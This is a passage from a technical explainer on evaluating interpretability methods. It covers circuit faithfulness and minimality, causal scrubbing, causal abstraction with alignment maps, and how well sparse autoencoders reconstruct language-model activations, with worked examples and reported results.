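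Under zero ablation, the complete circuit {h1, h2} in the three-unit network fails even the weakest of these requirements. Either unit can be removed without loss, so neither is a breaking point. Only {h1} and {h2} are cardinally minimal. A backup is superfluous under the four definitions, because the rest of the circuit is sufficient without it, but necessary under Wang and colleagues' criterion, because it matters once the other unit has been removed. When a paper reports a circuit as "minimal", the word could therefore mean either that the circuit has no backups or that it has all of them.

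### Why exact search is intractable

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or roughly 2 × 10⁴³. Nobody could test them all, but a clever algorithm might not need to. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether such an algorithm exists for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers like the one in the first section.

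One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. They proved that this and many similar problems are NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problems remain hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks. Many also remain hard when the circuit may be slightly larger than the smallest one, or when the algorithm only has to be right most of the time.

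The proofs concern the worst case, so the problem may be easier for trained networks, although Adolfi and colleagues think the practical failures of existing search methods suggest otherwise.

Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, take few tests to find. The researcher lists the components in some order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the researcher removes more, and if not, restores some. Halving the range each time finds a component whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful. For 144 heads, this takes about eight tests. The resulting circuit is known to need that component, but any number of its other components may be unnecessary.

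A circuit can be pruned by testing each component once and removing it if the circuit stays faithful without it. Repeating this pass until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, and the number of tests grows at most quadratically with the number of components. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit, which is a stronger guarantee, if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

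Ordinary measures of faithfulness are not monotonic, so adding heads to a circuit can make it score as less faithful. The naive indirect-object circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score, but the larger circuit that contained it was 0.46 away. With a tolerance of 0.2, only the naive circuit would count as faithful.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem by defining faithfulness more strictly. They use a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region instead of testing a sample. They join the circuit and its network into one network, then use the verifier to check that the relevant outputs of the two differ by no more than a set tolerance for any input in the region.

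They certify two properties. *Input robustness* means that the circuit matches the network on every input close to the chosen ones. *Patching robustness* means that the circuit still matches the network when the ablated parts take any values that inputs in a given region could produce. If the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of values from different inputs is also allowed, a circuit with both properties keeps them when components are added. Faithfulness is then monotonic, so one pass of removals ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

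Hadad and colleagues establish cardinal minimality using *blocking sets*, which are sets of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. They prove that, under monotonicity, a smallest set of components that includes at least one from each blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the three-unit network under zero ablation, the blocking sets are {h1, h2} and {h1, h2, h3}, and the smallest sets that include a component from both are {h1} and {h2}. If a researcher has found only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

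The experiments used four small image networks, with 8 to 72 components each. The smallest steers a taxiing aircraft, and the others classify handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. When the researchers used ordinary sampling with zero ablation, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits they found, depending on the network, passed the check for input robustness by matching their network throughout the region. The certified circuits all passed and were only slightly larger, but they took much longer to find. On the object classifier, the time per circuit rose from a fraction of a second to about 50 minutes.

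Little could be removed from that network when circuits had to be robust to patching. The certified circuits kept about 66 of its 72 filters on average. In the digit classifier, they kept 17 of 31 neurons.

The researchers tested the minimality guarantees only on the digit classifier, one image at a time, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs the circuit they found was as small as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller one exists. This is a much stronger result than any ablation score, but it covers only one image and its close neighbours in a 31-neuron network. The verifier cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantees also do not cover completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, so a provably smallest circuit may omit every backup, as {h1} does.

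### A circuit for in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the three criteria to models with three to four billion parameters. Each prompt contains example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. The model has to work out the labelling rule from the examples.

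In Gao and Gao's account, about twenty "writer" heads store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads find the labels stored with the same class as the new sentence and copy them. Two dozen "brake" heads counteract the model's tendency to repeat the latest label. The measure is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. At a margin of 2 nats, the model assigns the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

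The faithfulness test in Qwen3-4B kept the named heads and replaced the output of all other heads, but only at the final position. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. Separate experiments examine the storage step.

The result depended heavily on the replacement value. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the margin with one type of label fell from 1.13 to −0.79. A random set of heads gave −0.83 and no heads at all gave −0.82, so the test could not distinguish the proposed circuit from nothing. They attribute this to the size of the disturbance, since it replaced about a thousand heads with values far from their usual ones. Activations from similar prompts worked better, but only if those prompts used the same pair of labels. Gao and Gao had overlooked this in their first version, and mixing label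 pairs moved the results by up to a nat in either direction. With matched replacements drawn from other prompts, the margins were:

| Heads kept at the final position | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about that size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads clearly do better than chance but lose around half of the full model's margin. Gao and Gao found the other 110 heads in a later experiment with meaningful labels, and they describe the enlarged circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But the enlarged circuit has more than twice the full model's margin. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, it is less faithful than the 79 heads alone, because its distances from the full model are 0.89 and 1.26, compared with 0.28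 and 0.47 for the 79 heads. The heads outside the enlarged circuit lower the margin on balance, so the circuit may include all the parts that help the model answer correctly, but not all the parts that affect the answer.

Gao and Gao also use "completeness" to mean that heads chosen on one set of prompts have the same effect on new ones. The effect held on new prompts, where ablating twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. This is good evidence that the readers were not selected by chance, but unlike Wang and colleagues' test, it does not show whether the model has backups outside the circuit.

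No single head in the circuit is indispensable, since ablating any one of them worsened the result by at most 0.14 nats. Gao and Gao did not run the conditional version of this test, in which other heads are ablated first, and they report groups of heads instead of a minimal list. The heads in a group are not simply copies of each other. When Gao and Gao ablated seventeen of twenty readers, the margin for one type of label fell by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of that drop.

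### Scoring circuits of different sizes

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so a single faithfulness score can't show which of two search methods is better. The MIB benchmark avoids this by averaging faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. A method scores well if even its small circuits are faithful, and nobody has to decide which size is right.

The alternative is to compare sizes at equal faithfulness. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) does this for a program that learned to prune the roughly 32,000 connections of GPT-2 small. The faithfulness score is 1 − D/D₀, where D measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's and D₀ is the same distance with every connection cut. The score cannot exceed 1, so a circuit gets no credit for outperforming the model. On a task of choosing a pronoun, the program found a circuit of 628 connections with a score of 0.997. After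 some extra training on the task, it found one of 390 connections with a score of 0.995. The smaller circuit is better by this standard because the scores are nearly equal. Comparisons are harder when the larger circuit is noticeably more faithful, because the researcher then has to decide how many connections a gain in faithfulness is worth.

Averaging over sizes and matching faithfulness both reward compact circuits that are sufficient, and in the three-unit network both would favour {h1} over {h1, h2}. Khadka adds a check that ablating the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour, which {h1} would fail. But that check covers only the case where K is the whole circuit, and the subsets that showed the indirect-object circuit was incomplete contained only a few of its heads. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces such scores with statistical tests. Circuits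 built into a model by hand passed these tests, and circuits discovered in trained models passed them to varying degrees.

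## Testing a stated algorithm by causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what the part computes, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Ablating the second head in the Dursley example shows that the model needs it to predict "urs", but not whether the head detects an earlier "D", any capital letter or something else.

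Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction also test the stated computation. In causal scrubbing, a researcher swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, and checks whether the network still performs as well. In causal abstraction, the researcher changes an activation in a way that should alter the answer, and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

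### A hypothesis as a pair of graphs

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the post in which this AI safety organisation introduced the method, a hypothesis consists of three things:

- G, a graph of the network's own calculation, in which each node computes a value from the nodes that feed into it.
- I, a simpler graph of the calculation that the network supposedly carries out.
- c, a mapping that pairs each node of I with a different node of G. Wherever I has a connection, G must have the corresponding one.

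The hypothesis implies that any node of G without a partner in I is unimportant. Researchers may rewrite G in any form that gives the same output on every input, for example by splitting a head's output into a part that supposedly matters and a remainder. G usually includes the correct label and the loss, so its final output measures performance.

Suppose a network reads three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three, and node D combines their outputs. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether z₁ is above 3, B checks whether z₂ is above 3, D checks whether either condition holds, and C is unimportant. The mapping pairs nodes but doesn't translate their values, so the researcher doesn't need to know which activation of A means "yes". If the hypothesis is right, A's activations on any two inputs with z₁ above 3 should be interchangeable.

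### The scrubbing algorithm

The algorithm makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, all in the same run:

1. Draw a random reference input from the data and start at the output node.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a partner in I, draw a random input that gives the partner the same value as the reference input does. Compute the node's activation by applying steps 2 to 4 to it, with the new input as the reference.
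3. For the nodes that feed into the current one but have no partner in I, draw one unrestricted random input and use their activations on it.
4. Compute the current node from these substituted values.
5. Repeat the procedure for many reference inputs and average the performance, always scoring the output against the original reference input's label.

The recursion stops when it reaches the network's input. In the example, suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). The algorithm can take A's activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It can also take A's values of z₂ and z₃ from another input, because A supposedly ignores them. B's activation comes from an input with z₂ above 3, and C's from any input. A single run can therefore combine many inputs, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of I.

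Redwood Research argues for resampling on the grounds that calling an activation "unimportant" usually means it carries no information relevant to the task. It rarely means that the network never uses the activation, since replacing it with an enormous number would usually wreck the output. Resampling replaces the activation with its value on a random input, which preserves its usual distribution and removes only its connection with the current input.

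*Causal scrubbing: Appendix* illustrates the problem with zero and mean ablation. A model trained with dropout normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but switches to M3 when M2 is inactive. Zeroing M2 activates this backup, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 instead gives the model false information, and performance drops. Li and Janson would call this spoofing. Causal scrubbing counts the drop as evidence against the hypothesis that M2 is irrelevant, because M2's value should not matter if that hypothesis is true.

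Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage of performance recovered:

(L(random) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(random) − L(model))

L is the average loss, and L(random) is the loss after shuffling the labels so that they are unrelated to the model's outputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100%. According to the appendix, it is useful for comparing hypotheses but not very meaningful as a fraction.

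### The three-unit network under scrubbing

In the example network, h1, h2 and h3 all copy the bit x, and the output is 1 when h1 + h2 is at least 1. To test the hypothesis that only h1 carries x, causal scrubbing keeps h1 equal to x and gives h2 and h3 values from a random input. This is the same as resampling h2 and h3, so accuracy is again 75%, halfway between chance and the full network.

| Units that carry x, according to the hypothesis | Accuracy after scrubbing | Performance recovered |
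|---|---|---|
| h3 | 50% | 0% |
| h1 | 75% | 50% |
| h1, h2 | 100% | 100% |
| h1, h2, h3 | 100% | 100% |

Scrubbing detects that the hypothesis about h1 omits the backup, which zero ablation did not detect. But it doesn't penalise including the superfluous h3. Naming more parts, or attributing more information to them, only reduces the number of permitted swaps. Under the extreme hypothesis that every part carries the whole input, no permitted swap changes anything, so the score is always 100%.

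A high score is therefore evidence of completeness but not of minimality. To test minimality, the researcher must remove claims from the hypothesis and rerun the test. Here, dropping h3 doesn't change the score, while dropping h2 halves it.

The test also can't distinguish the claim that h1 represents x from the claim that it represents "not x". Two inputs that agree on x also agree on "not x", so both claims permit the same swaps.

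### Parentheses and induction

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Earlier work on the model had led to three claims:

1. Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains as many opening as closing ones. The other checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.
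2. The first two heads use only what they read at the first position. This includes the overall proportion of opening parentheses, which an earlier head computes.
3. The remaining head uses the nesting depth at every position.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of performance, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The score fell because more specific claims permit more swaps, and testing the full hypothesis could combine activations from 51 inputs in one run. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong, either omitting some routes for information or misdescribing some features.

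The other test was about induction, the behaviour in the Dursley example, in a two-layer model with attention heads but no feed-forward blocks. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and copies a *value* from the positions that match best. In the simple account, the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on the token before its position. On ordinary web text where induction is often useful, this account recovered 35% of the model's performance.

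Redwood Research then revised the explanation in three ways. The revisions let the head match a run of three tokens instead of one, let the query and value also use what the first layer had computed at their own position, and gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised explanation recovered 86%. The familiar two-head explanation therefore described a real part of the mechanism but left out most of what the model needed to perform well.

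It is less clear how good 86% is. In a comment on the post a few months later, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote it, admitted to not really knowing what the numbers meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the lower scores could mean that an explanation had minor gaps or that it was too incomplete for safety work. Shlegeris proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

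Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Shlegeris thinks this is partly because the method is hard to implement and partly because it gives explanations poor scores. But another researcher in the same discussion reported that an explanation of a small network for modular arithmetic held up quite well.

### False hypotheses that pass

Some wrong explanations pass because the swaps cannot distinguish them from the right one. If two features always occur together in the data, such as being a French word and appearing in a French sentence, inputs that agree on one also agree on the other. Redwood Research acknowledges that either description will then pass the test. This matters most when the model is given new data in which one feature occurs without the other.

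Similarly, if one node of I represents "sort the list", the test can't reveal whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort, because both produce the same output. The researcher can fix this by giving the intermediate steps of quicksort their own nodes. A network that uses mergesort should then fail the test, because its activations won't match those steps.

Averaging can also hide a mistake. Suppose a network should add several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1 with equal chance, but its answers are always 2 too high. Its average error is 2. A false hypothesis says that it ignores the last number, so the algorithm replaces that number at random:

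| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as replacement | 1 or −1 | 50% | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. Half of the individual answers have changed, but the ones that got better offset the ones that got worse. This can only happen if the network makes mistakes, since a perfect network's answers can't get better.

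An explanation can look better if it omits a part that worsens the model's performance, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. The remaining mechanism can then appear to contribute more than it does, which may compensate for a helpful part that is also missing.

The appendix gives a more extreme example. A model must either guess a bit it cannot compute or say "I don't know", which scores 0. In easy mode, a right guess scores 2 and a wrong one −1. In hard mode, the scores are 10 and −20. The model maximizes its expected score by guessing in easy mode and declining in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

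Now suppose that, under the hypothesis, the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. On a hard question, the scrubbing algorithm swaps in an input with the same hypothesized output. Half of these inputs are easy questions on which the model happens to guess the bit that is correct for the hard one. Because the swap supplies the correct answer in these cases, the scrubbed model earns 10 points on half of the hard questions, and its overall average rises to 2.625. A score far above the original would look suspicious, but a smaller increase could hide a gap elsewhere in the hypothesis.

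Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input, rather than their averages, would expose the mistake about the last number. Redwood Research prefers averages because a model's output also contains noise, which an explanation of its good performance need not reproduce. Even matching every output would not guarantee completeness. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with a single sin(x) gives the right output every time but omits two of the three parts.

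### Adding an adversary

The appendix proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. If the score then changes considerably, the original must have left out something that matters. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the model distinguishes easy from hard mode. That would rule out swaps between modes, and the score would fall from 2.625 to the true 0.25.

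Additions of this kind don't expose every mistake. In the sum example, swapping only within groups of inputs, however the groups are chosen, still replaces 1 with −1 exactly as often as −1 with 1, so the average error remains 2. A stronger adversary could choose the most damaging swap the hypothesis permits. Always inserting 1 raises the average error to 3, which shows that the last number matters.

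The adversarial test is also unfinished, because an adversary may need to rewrite the network's calculation as a different graph with the same outputs, and nobody has found a general way to combine that graph with the original one. Probably no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, according to the appendix, which compares explanations to arguments that later evidence can overturn, not to mathematical proofs.

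Shlegeris, who has since come to doubt that faithful explanations of large models are feasible, suggests treating the ordinary test as a strong prediction that making all the permitted swaps should leave average performance unchanged if the hypothesis is right. Any change in performance counts against the hypothesis. A hypothesis that passes this demanding test may still be refuted by other experiments.

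### Interchange interventions

Every swap in causal scrubbing preserves what a part supposedly represents. Causal abstraction also tests what happens when that value changes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the basic experiment, an *interchange intervention*, with two inputs called the base and the source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activation of the chosen part.
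2. Run the network on the base, but give that part its activation from the source.
3. Make the corresponding change in the proposed algorithm, giving one of its variables the value it has on the source.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such experiments in which the two outputs match. If they match for every permitted intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified description that stays correct when someone intervenes on its variables.

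A standard test case is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is two triangles followed by a square and a pentagon, so the answer is "false", and the source input ends with two squares. If the algorithm takes its result for the second pair from the source, both pairs count as matching and the answer becomes "true". A network that uses this algorithm should also change its answer to "true" when the corresponding activations come from the source.

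Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. It never intervenes on the algorithm, so it cannot check how the algorithm responds to a changed variable.

The three-unit network makes this difference concrete. Consider two algorithms with variables V1 and V2, both equal to x. One outputs 1 if either variable is 1, and the other only if both are. Researchers match V1 to h1 and V2 to h2, then draw the base and source at random:

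| Proposed output rule | Performance recovered by scrubbing | Interchange accuracy for V1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if V1 or V2 is 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 only if V1 and V2 are both 1 | 100% | 50% |

Causal scrubbing keeps V1 and V2 both equal to x, so the two rules always give the same answer. An interchange intervention can make V1 and V2 differ, and the network then outputs 1, as the "or" rule predicts.

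Interchange accuracy is also lower when the explanation omits the backup. If the algorithm has a single variable equal to x, matching that variable to h1 alone gives 75%, because h2 still holds the base value. Matching it to both h1 and h2 gives 100%. Adding h3 also gives 100%, so this test doesn't detect superfluous parts either.

### Searching for variables

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that in early work on causal abstraction, researchers had to choose which pairings of variables and network parts to test, and could miss a real structure by testing the wrong ones. The right pairings are harder to find in trained networks because they often spread a variable across many neurons, each of which also carries other information.

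*Distributed alignment search* searches for a suitable pairing automatically. It applies an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to a layer's activations and swaps some of the transformed values between source and base. It then applies the inverse of φ and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

In the original version, φ rotates the activation space, so each transformed value is the activation's component along some direction. In the three-unit network, a rotation can make (h1 + h2)/√2 a single variable. Swapping that variable changes both units together and gives 100% accuracy for the algorithm that copies x.

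Rotation also helped on the hierarchical equality task. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers could not match the two-step algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but could after rotating a hidden layer.

### When the map does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, researchers can align any network with any algorithm under five conditions:

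- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task correctly.

Under the second condition, the activations at each layer identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible φ can behave like a lookup table. When the experimenter combines transformed values from two inputs, the inverse of φ can convert the combination into whatever activation makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The match then comes from φ rather than from how the network normally works.

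Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so the researchers also tested whether training could find one. They trained a small network on hierarchical equality and compared orthogonal linear maps, which are essentially rotations, with non-linear maps, which were small invertible neural networks. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were available mainly in earlier layers. Accuracy with non-linear maps was nearly perfect in every layer, so those results did not support that conclusion. The most flexible map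 exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

The result was more extreme for Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, where non-linear maps gave 100% interchange accuracy for models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task during training. The untrained models therefore reached 100% without meeting the theorem's condition that the network solve the task.

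The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, so its score did not indicate when the model learned the task. The linear map's score followed the model's accuracy much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

The maps' accuracy stayed around 50% for a third algorithm on the equality task, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. On the indirect-object task, a map trained with one set of names failed on prompts with entirely different names. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names rather than how the model identifies indirect objects in general.

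### Restricting the map

The failure on new names suggests a better test, which is to try the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. The map should still work if the explanation describes a general procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard also emphasise generalisation and prediction. They hold that whether a system implements an algorithm always depends on the class of mappings permitted, and that the choice of class depends on what the explanation is for. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same difficulty decades ago, arguing that loose enough mappings would let almost any physical system count as running almost any program.

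Most interpretability research allows only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent features as directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have an independent reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principled rule for doing so.

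Linear maps can be misleading too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gender of a sentence's subject determines the number of its verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent English model follows this rule, but a rotation followed by an invertible linear transformation of just two coordinates made a Pythia model appear to follow it. The map combined a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined variable carried information between the two directions, although the model doesn't normally connect them.

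The same map produced a more plausible explanation of addition. To add 27 and 64, an ordinary algorithm records that 7 + 4 exceeds 9 and carries a one to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B solves such problems with over 99% accuracy. Rotations alone did not align the model with this algorithm, but the slightly more flexible map located a variable that changed the tens digit as predicted.

The researchers then ablated the two dimensions containing that variable. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The supposed carry variable could control the answer, but the model's accuracy on addition barely depended on it. Self-repair could have hidden some of the ablation's effect, so the result is strong but not conclusive evidence against the explanation.

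## Reconstruction as a measure of what a feature dictionary misses

The tests so far start from one behaviour and a proposed explanation of it, but a feature dictionary is supposed to list the features that a whole layer represents on any input. Researchers usually judge how complete a dictionary is by rebuilding the layer's activations from it and treating whatever they can't rebuild as missing.

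### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

Most dictionaries for language models come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to copy the activations of a larger one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe a standard version. An encoder turns an activation a, which is a list of n numbers, into m non-negative numbers f₁ to fₘ, where m is usually much larger than n. A decoder then uses these numbers to rebuild the activation:

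f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are constants that the SAE learns along with the weights W. Each d is a direction of length 1. The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary, and an entry together with its activation f is a *latent*. Training minimises the average of

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the latents to zero on each input, and the constant λ sets its strength. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero instead of using a penalty.

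This objective has no term for concepts or for what the network does with the activation afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore recommends reporting separately how well an SAE reconstructs activations, whether it recovers the right features, and whether it preserves the model's behaviour.

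### Variance explained

The size of the squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by their total variance:

variance explained = 1 − (average of |a − â|²) / (average of |a − ā|²)

Here ā is the mean activation. A dictionary that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The score gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose h3 in the three-unit network were 10x instead of x. Its variance would be 25, compared with ¼ each for h1 and h2. A dictionary that reconstructed only h3 and left the other two at their means would explain 98% of the variance, but the network's output would be no better than a guess.

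Something similar happens in language models. Early layers often write a few enormous values, known as massive activations, which can put nearly all the variance of later layers along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, where this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is its share and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, then

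share unexplained elsewhere ≈ share unexplained overall / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The fraction of variance they missed was about 890 times larger outside that direction than overall.

Some published dictionaries don't have this problem. Delisle and Tan found that the two error rates differed by only 2% to 5% in typical dictionaries from three public collections, including one by OpenAI that rescales activations before encoding them. In the Qwen Scope collection, however, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the overall figure. Most of that gap disappeared in the early and middle layers they tested when they excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme values. A figure for variance explained is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the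 researchers treated such values.

### Loss recovered and training compute

Variance explained takes no account of how the network uses an activation. To measure that, researchers insert the rebuilt activations into the network in place of the originals and record the loss. They often report the share of loss recovered:

(L(ablated) − L(dictionary)) / (L(ablated) − L(intact))

The normalised score for circuits can also be applied to a dictionary. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 when intact, 3.2 with the dictionary inserted and 8.0 with the layer ablated. The dictionary recovers (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 96% of the loss. If a less damaging ablation gives a loss of 6.0, the same dictionary recovers 2.8 / 3.0 = 93%. The score rises with the damage the ablation does, even though inserting the dictionary raises the loss by 0.2 in both cases.

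A rise of 0.2 may also be worse than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as developers use more compute for training. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. On that estimate, a rise from 3.0 to 3.2 matches dividing the compute by (3.2/3.0)²⁰, or about 3.6. A model with this dictionary inserted would therefore predict text about as well as one trained with just over a quarter of the compute, despite the score of 96%.

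*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) makes this comparison for GPT-4. With an SAE of 16 million latents inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Models with equal loss can have different abilities, so this doesn't show which abilities the dictionary left out. But it gives a better sense of how much was missing than a percentage measured against an ablated network.

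### What the remainder contains

Researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild its "dark matter". If it consisted of rare features that didn't fit in a small dictionary, a large enough dictionary would include them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this idea in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs for two Gemma models and a Llama model.

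Engels and colleagues first predicted the error, a − â, from the original activation a using a linear formula. This explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. The predictions use the full activation, including everything the dictionary missed, so predicting the error is not the same as understanding it.

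Larger dictionaries reduced the total error, but their error was high on largely the same tokens as that of smaller ones. The improvement came mainly from the linearly predictable part of the error. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the non-linear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. It shrank somewhat in other layers, though there were fewer SAEs to compare there. A more powerful encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the non-linear part.

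The non-linear part also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. A new SAE trained on the non-linear part of the error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are modest, and the comparison used the errors of only one SAE.

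The network uses what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues added each part of this error back to the reconstruction, and each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. An earlier study suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful, because they raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. According to later work that Engels and colleagues cite, this difference disappears if the random change is the difference between two real activations. The errors therefore appear to do about as much harm as other realistic changes of the same length.

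*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes another way that a larger dictionary could fail to find more features. Some features vary continuously along a curve instead of being present or absent. If a feature's possible values form a circle, an SAE can represent it with 4 latents, each covering an arc, and can reconstruct it more accurately with 8 or 24. Training might then use new latents to refine the reconstruction of a common circular feature rather than to represent rare features that the dictionary lacks.

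In their model of this trade-off, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and covering a curved feature with n latents leaves an error proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of features found per latent tends to zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

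Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real networks, because nobody has measured α or β for them. When their artificial features also varied in strength, the benefit of extra latents soon levelled off, which would prevent the problem. If the problem does occur, the missing features would be rare ones, which also contribute least to the average error.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

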